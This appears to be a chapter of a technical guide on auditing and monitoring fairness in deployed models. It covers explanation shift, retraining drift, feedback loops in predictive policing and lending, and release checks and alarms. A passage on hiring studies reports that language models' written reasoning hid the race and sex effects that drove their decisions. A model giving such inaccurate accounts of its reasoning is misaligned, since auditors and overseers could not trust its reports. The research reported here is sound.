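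The results on real data are less clear-cut. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Mougan Navarro (2025) trained income models on data without a particular racial group, then added growing numbers of that group to the new data. The detector's AUC rose closely with the group's share (correlation 0.98), but a standard statistical test of the inputs did just as well (0.99). The advantage of explanation shift here is that it indicates which inputs affect the model. The signal can also be weak. When Asian people made up half of the new records, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the types of model and detector.

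Mougan Navarro also trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and applied them to 2018 data from every state and Puerto Rico. For the model that predicts income, the shift was smallest in California and largest in Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most. For a model that predicts long commutes, the largest shift was in Puerto Rico according to the 2023 paper, but in Kansas according to the thesis. An auditor should therefore treat such a ranking as a reason to investigate further, not as a finding.

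The method cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, known as concept shift. If a recession makes borrowers with the same income more likely to default, the model will still score new applicants as before, so its Shapley values will not change even though its predictions have become wrong. Once outcomes are available, the owner can train a new version and compare its Shapley values with the old version's for the same people. In another artificial test by Mougan Navarro, this comparison revealed a change that did not show up in the distributions of inputs, outcomes or predictions.

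Explanation shift does not measure a gap between groups, either. An owner who has group data could also run the group inspector on each new batch, since it needs no outcomes.

### Race and sex inside language models

A language model receives a CV as text, so there is no short list of inputs to divide the credit for a decision among. Many language models can give reasons for a decision, but those reasons may leave out what influenced it.

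In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs with names that suggested the applicant's race and sex, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

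Describing Meta's culture in the prompt raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering removed these gaps, but gaps returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%.

The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which changing only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and again found no mention of either. An auditor who relied on the stated reasons would have missed the bias.

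The researchers also tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. At each layer, a language model turns every piece of text into a list of numbers, called an activation. The editing method has four steps:

1. Run the model on simple, made-up prompts about people of different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
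3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model processes a real CV, move each activation, v, to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it unchanged: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if the two groups' averages are 2 and 4, the midpoint is 3, and an activation at 4.5 moves to 3. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex together, at every layer.

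The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Because the researchers had found the directions using different prompts, this suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. This result is stronger evidence than a written reason because changing the model's internal representation of race changed its decisions.

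The edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the bias in two smaller models and worked poorly with differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks's method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it. Retraining can also move the directions, so the owner would need to find them again and repeat the tests. The study compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description.

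In later tests, the results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 paired tests of race on each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. But these prompts gave only the employer, job title, location and date, so a model with no significant gap in these tests could still show bias with the longer prompts that led to bias in the 2025 study.

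The direction of the bias can also change with the wording of a job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates because of inclusive language and penalised them because of language about cultural fit. Inclusive language cannot be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description and found gaps of similar size.

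Telling a model to ignore race or sex does not reliably remove bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese CVs and found that they still favoured women after being told to disregard names and gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), such instructions reduced bias overall but reversed it in some cases. They also moved the model's answers further from those it gave when the information was missing. Removing the information is therefore better than asking a model to ignore it, although proxies for it can remain.

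### The limits of explanations

An explanation describes a model and does not establish causes outside it. In the screening example, the Shapley values show that the model gives women lower scores because of their work records. They don't show why women have more career breaks, or whether people who take breaks do the job worse. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that dividing a gap among inputs ignores the possibility that one input affects another. If a career break leads to a lower test result, the test's share of the gap is partly an effect of the break.

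Explanations also do not show whether the prediction target is appropriate. A Shapley analysis of the health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have shown which inputs raised a patient's predicted cost, but not that cost was a poor measure of need.

Different methods can give different answers about the same model. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied five related ways of dividing credit, including the Shapley value, to the Adult dataset. Most indicated that age and weekly hours disadvantaged women and that marital status disadvantaged men. The researchers suggest taking a majority vote, which can reduce the influence of one unusual method but does not help if most methods share a flaw. They also cite work by Marques-Silva and Huang showing that Shapley values can give too much credit to irrelevant inputs.

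A developer can also build a model whose explanations are misleading. An auditor who suspects that an input causes the gap should therefore test it directly, by having the owner retrain the model without it and measuring the gap again. If the gap barely changes, either the input was not the cause or other inputs have taken its place.

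## How retraining and feedback change bias over time

Fairness drift is a change over time in the gap between groups on a chosen measure. It can occur after launch for three reasons. The people a model scores, or their circumstances, may change. An update may help some groups more than others. The model's own decisions may also alter the data later used to retrain it. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on newer data will usually help if the population has changed, but it can make the bias worse if the model's decisions have distorted that data.

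In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) use hospitals to illustrate the difference between changes in data that happen regardless of a model and changes the model causes. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever a model predicts. A triage model that affects when patients come to hospital changes its own future data.

### Ten years of surgery at veterans' hospitals

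*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) examined population change and model updates using 1,739,666 surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals. The researchers used data from 2013 to train three models to predict whether a patient would die, have an unplanned readmission or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and did not use race as an input. Their design followed a risk calculator that US surgeons use when discussing operations with patients.

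The researchers checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its calibration worsened across the whole population. Each update recalibrated the model on recent cases, using a statistical test that favoured the smallest adjustment that would help. They updated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

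The frozen copy does not change, so any drift in its results must come from changes in patients, care or record-keeping. Any difference in results between the copies must come from the updates. The researchers ran the models on past records, and no doctor acted on the predictions, so feedback cannot explain the results.

From 2013 to 2023, women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The pandemic disrupted all three outcomes in 2020. The table shows how the main gaps changed. Accuracy is the share of predictions that were right, and the calibration gap compares how far predicted risks were from observed rates in each group.

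| Model and gap | Frozen copy | Updated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Grew | Also grew |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Grew | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, so larger than in the frozen copy in later years |

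For pneumonia, the model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients at launch. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, so the gap probably narrowed and reversed before it grew. An auditor who recorded only the size of the gap could have mistaken the initial narrowing for progress. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap.

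Higher accuracy sometimes came with a larger share of missed cases. At launch, the models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms for women. But the true positive rate for women was 18 points lower in the pneumonia model and 14 points lower in the readmission model. When complications are rare, accuracy mostly reflects false alarms and barely reflects missed cases. Updating the readmission model improved its overall accuracy but reduced its true positive rate to below the launch level.

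The paper claims in its discussion that updating reduced the growth in the pneumonia model's accuracy gap by sex, but this is inconsistent with its statistical test, which showed no difference between the two copies.

### Why an update can favour the larger group

The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating the model then helped men more and restored the gap. Davis and colleagues suggest that men benefited more because they accounted for about ten times as many cases as women.

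Recalibrating a model can improve its overall calibration while making its predictions less accurate for a smaller group. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a set of patients, of whom 91% are men and 9% are women. The true risk has since fallen to 6% for the men but is still 10% for the women. A recalibration that treats all the patients alike lowers the prediction to their average risk, which is about 6.4% (0.91 × 6% + 0.09 × 10%). The error falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4 for men, but rises from zero to 3.6 for women.

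An alarm that watches only the whole population has a similar weakness, because a large error in a small group barely moves the average.

The study's quarterly samples were too small to analyze racial groups other than Black and white patients, and its initial estimates for women were imprecise. The researchers described the work as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a significance threshold of 1% instead of the usual 5%. They measured predictions but not the effects on patients' care. They also only recalibrated the models, so the study doesn't show how full retraining would have affected the gaps.

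### When decisions change the data

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions shape the data it is later trained on. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five types of loop by what the decision changes.

| What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | Non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that misunderstands them, so it receives even less of their speech |
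| The people themselves | A news recommender changes its readers' opinions |
| What the records say about them | A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score |
| Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the performance only of the people it hires |
| The outcome | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

Several feedback loops can operate at once. For example, a borrower who is refused a loan may stop applying, miss the chance to build a credit record, and leave the lender with no repayment outcome to learn from.

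The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Suppose two districts have the same true crime rate, but past records show 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because police used to spend more time in A. Each week, the software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the officers record ten crimes there.

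| Week | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 5 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 20 | 260 | 40 | 87% |

Crime continues in B, but nobody records it. An auditor who compared the software's forecasts with the new records would find the forecasts correct every week.

The rule for assigning patrols matters as much as the biased records. If police split their patrols evenly and recorded five crimes a week in each district, A's share would fall to 57% after five weeks and keep falling towards 50%. If they divided patrols in proportion to past records, they would record about six crimes in A for every four in B, so the old bias would persist without growing, with A's share staying near 60%.

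### The urn model and its correction

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls to analyse patrols sent in proportion to records. Each colour stands for a district and each ball for a recorded crime. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, and send the only officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
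3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

When the districts have equal crime rates, each colour's share settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on chance, so more data will not show that the rates are equal. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, A's long-run share averages 60% and has about a 95% chance of lying between 50% and 70%.

When the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually accounts for nearly all the records in the urn. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the records approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime. This can take a very long time. B's records grow roughly as A's raised to the power of 1.1, so if the two start level, B reaches a 90% share only after A's records have grown about 3.5-billion-fold. B's share grows much faster in a system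 that discards old records, because the early, more balanced records no longer offset the newer ones.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model on estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, and let old records expire. Between the two districts with the most past records, one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model assigned it all of them. Giving equal weight to crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. With that change, the paper's formula puts the district's share at about 60%, assuming that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

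One correction discards crime records in proportion to how often police visit a district. If district A receives 90% of patrols and district B receives 10%, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, 100 patrols might discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the system would keep nine from each. Reports from residents do not need this correction because they do not depend on patrols.

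In simulations, the corrected urn moved towards the true rates. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing system, although the results remained noisy. It filtered PredPol's input and left the software unchanged. The correction does not help in the example where A receives every patrol, because B then has no new records to keep. It assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate.

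### What later policing studies found

Reports from residents are a less reliable safeguard than the urn model assumes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less crime, regardless of the real crime rate.

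A 2018 field trial by Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine what happens as an algorithm's decisions accumulate in its data, so it provides little evidence about feedback.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where past crimes were densest. One version used a month of records and the other at least a year. They ran each system in eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

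With PredPol, police became more concentrated in a few neighbourhoods in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with short-term hot-spot policing and in three with the long-term version. Counting past crimes can therefore create a feedback loop even without a sophisticated model. PredPol was usually the fairest of the three on average over the 300 days, but its gaps changed faster on most measures, so its ranking might have been different in a longer simulation.

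The difference in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods grew in four of the eight settings for PredPol and in two for each version of hot-spot policing. The urn model would suggest steady growth instead. Where the gap narrowed, police were moving from one group's neighbourhoods towards the other's, so it could have reopened in the opposite direction. PredPol mostly shifted police towards white neighbourhoods when it used all crime records, and towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults.

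These results depend on the simulation's assumptions that recorded crimes were all the crimes that occurred, that the reporting rate was the same in every neighbourhood and that patrols had no effect on crime. The results are stronger evidence that the direction of bias can change with the data than that Baltimore's police would favour any particular group.

### Learning only from accepted people

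Police patrols find some crimes and miss others, but a lender that refuses an applicant learns nothing about whether that person would have repaid. Outcomes observed only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining on such data can go wrong, even when the population never changes.

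In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. Suppose 10% of applicants have a long credit history, coded as x = 1, and 90% have a short one, coded as x = −1. The lender's model learns a single number, θ, which must lie between 0 and some maximum, say 5. The score is θ × x, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. A standard formula converts the score to a probability of repayment, with a score of zero meaning 50%.

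If the lender knew everyone's outcome, retraining would set θ to zero. Any higher value would improve the predictions for the 10% with long histories but worsen them for the other 90%. Everyone would then score zero, and the lender would accept them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above zero and sees only the outcomes of accepted people. It accepts only applicants with long histories, and they all repay. The largest θ allowed, 5, fits those records best, so the next version of the model uses it. That version gives applicants with short histories a 0.7% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 100%. Every further retraining produces the same θ, because the lender's records contain no case that the model got wrong.

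The example is deliberately extreme. Unlike most real models, its model cannot give everyone a high score. The example proves that retraining on accepted people can end as far as possible from the right answer, but not that this is common.

Selective labels also limit audits. A lender can compare default rates among accepted members of two groups, but it cannot calculate how often it refuses people in each group who would have repaid. One remedy is to collect outcomes for some refused people.

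### When repeated retraining settles

In performative prediction, a framework Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, deploying a model changes the data it will later receive. Deploying a model with parameters θ results in a distribution of people and outcomes, D(θ). The owner repeatedly deploys a model, collects data from D(θ) and fits the best model to those data. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

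Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Each symbol measures one step in the loop:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most ε × d.
- β measures how strongly the data pull on the model. If the data shift by a certain distance, the slope of the loss, which tells training which way to move the parameters, changes by at most β times that distance.
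- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss holds the best parameters firmly in place, so a change in slope moves them by at most that change divided by γ.

Two models that start a distance d apart are therefore at most (εβ/γ) × d apart after one round of retraining. If ε is 0.5, β is 2 and γ is 4, the ratio is 0.25, so each round leaves the model at most a quarter of its previous distance from the stable one. The proof assumes that the owner sees outcomes for everyone, which selective labels prevent. A strict cut-off can also make the data change abruptly after a tiny change in the model, so there may be no finite ε.

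A stable model may still be unfair. Suppose a lender charges higher interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, and the extra cost causes some of them to default. Without this effect, groups A and B would both have a default rate of 5%. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.5 points to the actual default rate in A and 0.75 points in B, whose members have less in savings. Each time the lender retrains the model, the actual rate becomes the next prediction. The predictions eventually settle at 10% for A and 20% for B.

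| Retraining | Predicted default rate, A | Predicted default rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 16.4% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% |

Once the model settles, its predictions are correct for both groups. A calibration audit at that point would find nothing wrong, even though the model caused the entire gap between the groups.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences outcomes, as long as part of the outcome, called the stable signal, does not depend on the model. On a video site, for example, watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on how prominently the site displays it.

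The proof relies on regularization, a penalty on large predictions. Suppose each unit of prediction adds k units to the outcome. Without a penalty, retraining settles only if k is between −1 and 1. A penalty of strength δ widens that range to between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. If k is 2, the distance from the settling point doubles every round without a penalty, but with δ at 4 it shrinks to two-fifths of its previous value each round. The final predictions rank people by the stable signal but are usually too large or too small.

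That ranking is reliable only if k is the same for everyone, which it is not in the lending example. There, a penalty of δ = 1 would give final predictions of 3.3% for A and 4% for B, both too low because the actual default rates would be 6.7% and 8%. But a less accurate model can do less harm when its predictions affect what people pay. Here the lender would charge less for risk, so the gap in actual defaults would be 1.3 points instead of 10.

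The stable signal can also be biased, as the arrest records in the COMPAS debate may have been.

### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to retrain when the system's owner has no outcomes for people who were refused. Training uses the recorded outcomes of accepted people. For refused people, it assumes only that the probability of repayment lies within a range, and it penalises the model roughly as if the true probability were at whichever end of that range makes the model's prediction worse.

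The range for a refused applicant's repayment probability comes from similar people whom the lender has accepted at some point. Suppose repayment probability can change by at most 15 points for each unit of difference between applicants. If accepted people one unit away from the refused applicant repay 60% of the time, the applicant's probability must be between 45% and 75%. If another group of accepted people, half a unit away from the applicant, repays 40% of the time, the probability must also be between 32.5% and 47.5%. Together, these limits narrow the range to 45% to 47.5%. The range can narrow further as successive versions of the model accept different people.

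The researchers proved that, if εβ/γ is below 1, this procedure eventually keeps the model within a distance of κ/(1 − εβ/γ) from the stable model that full data would produce. They did not prove that the model stops changing. Here κ is the most that one round of worst-case retraining can differ from one round on full data. If κ is 0.1 and εβ/γ is 0.5, the limit is 0.2.

They tested the method in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After every round, scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. Every version of the model also had a penalty for differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants.

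The worst-case method nearly matched a model trained on everyone's outcomes, and came closer to that model's stable parameters than the alternatives did. Training only on accepted people did worse, and adding accepted people from earlier rounds barely helped. Another method, designed to correct for missing outcomes by estimating each person's chance of acceptance, failed completely because it requires everyone to have some chance of acceptance, and a strict cut-off gives some people none.

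The method's main weakness is that it assumes a limit on how sharply repayment can differ between similar people. The lender cannot learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, because refused applicants might behave very differently. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the correct value. Setting the limit 50% too high increased the distance from the stable model from 0.21 to 0.28 but left the prediction loss unchanged. Setting it too low brought the model closer in this simulation, but the guarantee may then fail. When the researchers estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, the distance rose to 0.36, but the loss increased by only 0.001.

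The experiment is also a limited test of fairness. The penalty compares scores, which the lender has for all applicants, so missing outcomes do not affect it directly. The results do not show whether the method would reduce a gap in error rates. The guarantee also does not account for sampling error, which matters most for small groups.

### Loops that reduce a gap

Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias. If a lender starts to accept members of a group with little credit history, feedback can help the group, because those who repay build better records. The same feedback harms a group whose members receive loans they cannot afford.

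Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that offers follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B would be readmitted without follow-up, and that follow-up halves the risk. If the hospital offers it to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 15%, only group A qualifies. Group A's readmission rate then falls to 10%, the same as group B's.

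Retraining can undo this success. The new records show a 10% readmission rate in both groups, so the next version predicts 10% for everyone and group A loses its follow-up. Group A's readmission rate then returns to 20%, and the version after that restores the follow-up. A hospital can break this cycle by recording who received follow-up and training the model to predict the risk of readmission without it. This requires data on similar patients who did not receive follow-up.

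## Monitoring each new version and deciding whether to release it

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla describes a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later the lender retrains it, and the gap in selection rates grows past the level that would have stopped the launch. Nobody notices, because the lender's dashboard shows overall accuracy, which hasn't changed, and nobody is measuring the gap. To avoid this, the system's owner needs useful records, a check before each release and an alarm afterwards.

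### What to log

The owner should store the following for every decision.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Model version | Tracing a change in the gap to one version |
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | Running a new version on the same people |
| Score and threshold | Telling a change in the scores from a change in the cut-off |
| The model's recommendation and the final decision | Checking whether staff widen or narrow the gap |
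| Outcome, and the date it became known | Comparing error rates among cases of the same age |

Suppose an update changes both the model and its threshold, and the share of women invited to interview then falls from 30% to 26%. The owner cannot determine the cause from a log of decisions alone. If the log also includes the scores, the owner can apply the old threshold to the new scores. If the share returns to 30%, the new threshold caused the fall.

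Group membership belongs in a separate file with restricted access, linked to the log by a code, so that the people making decisions don't see it.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many audits. For example, a borrower may default years after getting a loan.

Few developers seem to log fairness. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on GitHub. Of 5,733 calls to software libraries for responsible AI, 5,120 concerned privacy and only 118 concerned fairness. The researchers also found that developers do not routinely log group fairness measures. They had chosen projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, so ordinary projects may well do worse.

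### Windows and minimum group sizes

A window is the batch of decisions over which the owner calculates a gap. Each window should cover only one version of the model, because a gap calculated across two versions may not describe either. For a model that learns online, each saved copy can count as a version. Closing a window after a set number of decisions in the smallest group is better than closing it on a fixed date.

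Very small groups can distort the results. Many tools report the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups, and a group of one person can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Narla's test data from COMPAS included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized odds gap, the largest difference between groups in either error rate, was 100 percentage points with these groups included and 29.6 without them.

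Narla set aside groups with fewer than 30 records. This removes the most absurd results, but 30 people are still too few to measure a modest gap. If the model selects 30% of them, the margin of error is about ±16 percentage points, compared with ±4 for a group of 500. The earlier sample-size formula shows how many people are needed to measure a particular gap.

A group below the minimum should still appear in the report, marked as too small to judge. The owner can combine the group's decisions from several windows of the same version, or have someone review its cases individually.

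### Comparing the candidate with the current model

A release check can follow these steps:

1. Before seeing any results, decide how much any group's error rates may worsen and how large a gap is acceptable.
2. Run the candidate and the current model on a fixed test set that neither has trained on.
3. Run both on recent cases.
4. Compare the two versions' results separately for each group.
5. Run the candidate silently on live cases.
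6. Use it for a small random share of decisions, then for all of them if the limits hold.
7. Keep the old version ready to take over.

A new version can narrow the gap between groups by treating the better-off group worse, so the release rule should also limit how much each group's error rate can rise. The owner should compare each candidate with both the current version and the version that passed the launch audit. Otherwise, a rule that allows a group's error rate to rise by 1 point per release could let it rise by 4 points in a year with four releases.

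Running both versions on the same people makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the benefits office tests the current model and a candidate on 1,000 honest claimants from group B. Both wrongly flag the same 55 people. The current model also flags 15 others, and the candidate flags a different 30, so the false positive rate would rise from 7% to 8.5%. Only the 45 people whom the versions treat differently affect this comparison, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. With a separate sample of 1,000 for each version, it would run from −0.8 to 3.8 points.

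If the office's limit is an increase of 2 points, the estimate of 1.5 is acceptable, but the interval also includes increases above the limit. Under a cautious rule, the office would approve the candidate only when the whole interval is below the limit. That would take data on about 6,900 claimants if the estimate stayed at 1.5. An office that cannot collect that much data has to accept more risk or keep the current model.

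The fixed test set and the recent cases can give different answers.

| Candidate's gap on the fixed test set | Candidate's gap on recent cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than the current model's | Larger | The candidate treats one group worse |
| No larger | Larger | The candidate does badly on newer kinds of cases |
| Larger | No larger | The candidate does badly on older kinds of cases, which may return |

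If both versions have a larger gap on recent cases than on the fixed set, the population or the records have probably changed. The frozen copies in the veterans' hospital study served the same purpose.

Both sets have weaknesses. Developers who see results from the same test set at every release will gradually choose models that suit it, so the owner should replace some of the set's records from time to time. Recent cases have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only after certain decisions. A lender, for example, cannot check the candidate model's decisions about people its current model refused.

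### Silent running and rollback

In a silent run, also called shadow deployment, the candidate scores live cases but the current model still makes the decisions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. The owner can see which people would receive a different decision and find faults that a test set would miss, such as an input that arrives blank for one region. Because nobody acts on the candidate's scores, a silent run cannot reveal feedback.

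A limited release can help the owner separate, at least in part, the effects of a candidate version from other changes. If the owner assigns 5% of cases to the candidate at random, any later difference between those cases and the rest comes from the candidate or from chance. But that 5% may include too few cases from a small group for the owner to detect anything except a serious fault.

To return to the old version, the owner needs the model, its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs. The old version may have become less fair since it was replaced. The owner can check by running it alongside the new one without using its outputs.

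Switching back to an earlier version does not undo the decisions that the faulty version made. Staff can use the log to find the people affected and reconsider their cases. The owner can also use it to remove those records from the next round of training, or correct them first.

### What to watch while outcomes are delayed

While waiting for outcomes, the owner can compare groups on selection rates, missing inputs, how often staff overrule the model and how often people appeal decisions. Explanation shift, described earlier, can show whether the model has begun to use its inputs differently.

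Many banks monitor the distribution of scores with the Population Stability Index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band now, a, with the share at launch, e:

PSI = sum over bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

A PSI above 0.2 usually counts as a significant shift, although Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis. A PSI calculated for all applicants together can also miss a drastic change in a small group. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups score above a cut-off at launch. That share later falls to 10% in group B but stays the same in group A, which makes up 90% of applicants. With two score bands, one above the cut-off and one below, the PSI is 0.006 for all applicants and 0.88 for group B.

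Early outcomes can mislead if one group's cases are newer than another's. A loan granted last month has had little time to default, so if a lender has only recently started to attract applicants from group B, the group's default rate will look low. The lender should compare the groups' default rates over the same period after each loan was granted, such as the first 90 days.

Some software estimates error rates from the model's own probabilities. If 100 flagged claims have an average predicted risk of 60%, it estimates that 40 of the flags are wrong. The method relies on well-calibrated probabilities, and Solozobov warns that it typically overestimates performance once the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

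Solozobov used about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset to test several indicators that don't require outcomes. He added artificial changes to the data and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Together, the indicators detected the change in every test that altered the inputs. They detected nothing when the only change was in how the inputs relate to fraud (concept shift), so the owner has to obtain some outcomes sooner. The benefits office, for example, could investigate a small random sample of claims each week. The experiment did not measure gaps between groups.

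### Checking a confidence interval in each window

The simplest alarm calculates a confidence interval for the gap in each window. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring tool, sends an alert when the interval for a bias measure falls outside an allowed range, according to Narla. The interval also shows how large the gap may be.

Every check is another chance of a false alarm. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. The usual 5% guarantee assumes a sample size fixed in advance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when people can stop or update a system at any time.

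One remedy is to halve the permitted risk of a false alarm at each check, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But by the tenth check the permitted risk is only about 0.005%, and the alarm will detect only very large gaps.

### Adding up small excesses

Judging each window separately can also miss a gap that is always slightly too large. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from one window to the next. Narla uses a limit of 0.10 for the gap in selection rates and adds 0.01 of slack, so that trivial excesses don't count:

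S = max(0, previous S + gap − 0.11)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 0.10.

| Week | Gap | Gap − 0.11 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 (alarm) |

S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks does not delay the alarm if the gap later widens. A constant gap of 0.12 triggers the alarm in week 11, and a gap of 0.22 triggers it immediately. A constant gap of 0.105 never triggers it, even though that gap is over the limit.

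The rule does not adjust for sample size. Suppose a model selects 30% of both groups, and the owner measures the gap each week from 50 people per group. Chance alone will produce a gap above 0.11 in nearly one week in four. Even with no real gap, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is more than two in three. The owner should therefore simulate the rule with the system's own selection rates and sample sizes before choosing the slack and the alarm level.

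In September 2026, Narla published a test of this monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. All the models' thresholds had been adjusted to equalize selection rates. Narla simulated drift by moving each gap at a constant rate 60% of the way back to its size before the adjustment.

The monitor flagged nine of the 21 models within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.10. Five others had met the limit, and the monitor flagged them seven or eight steps into the drift. It never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but the simulation ended before enough excess had built up for the monitor to flag it.

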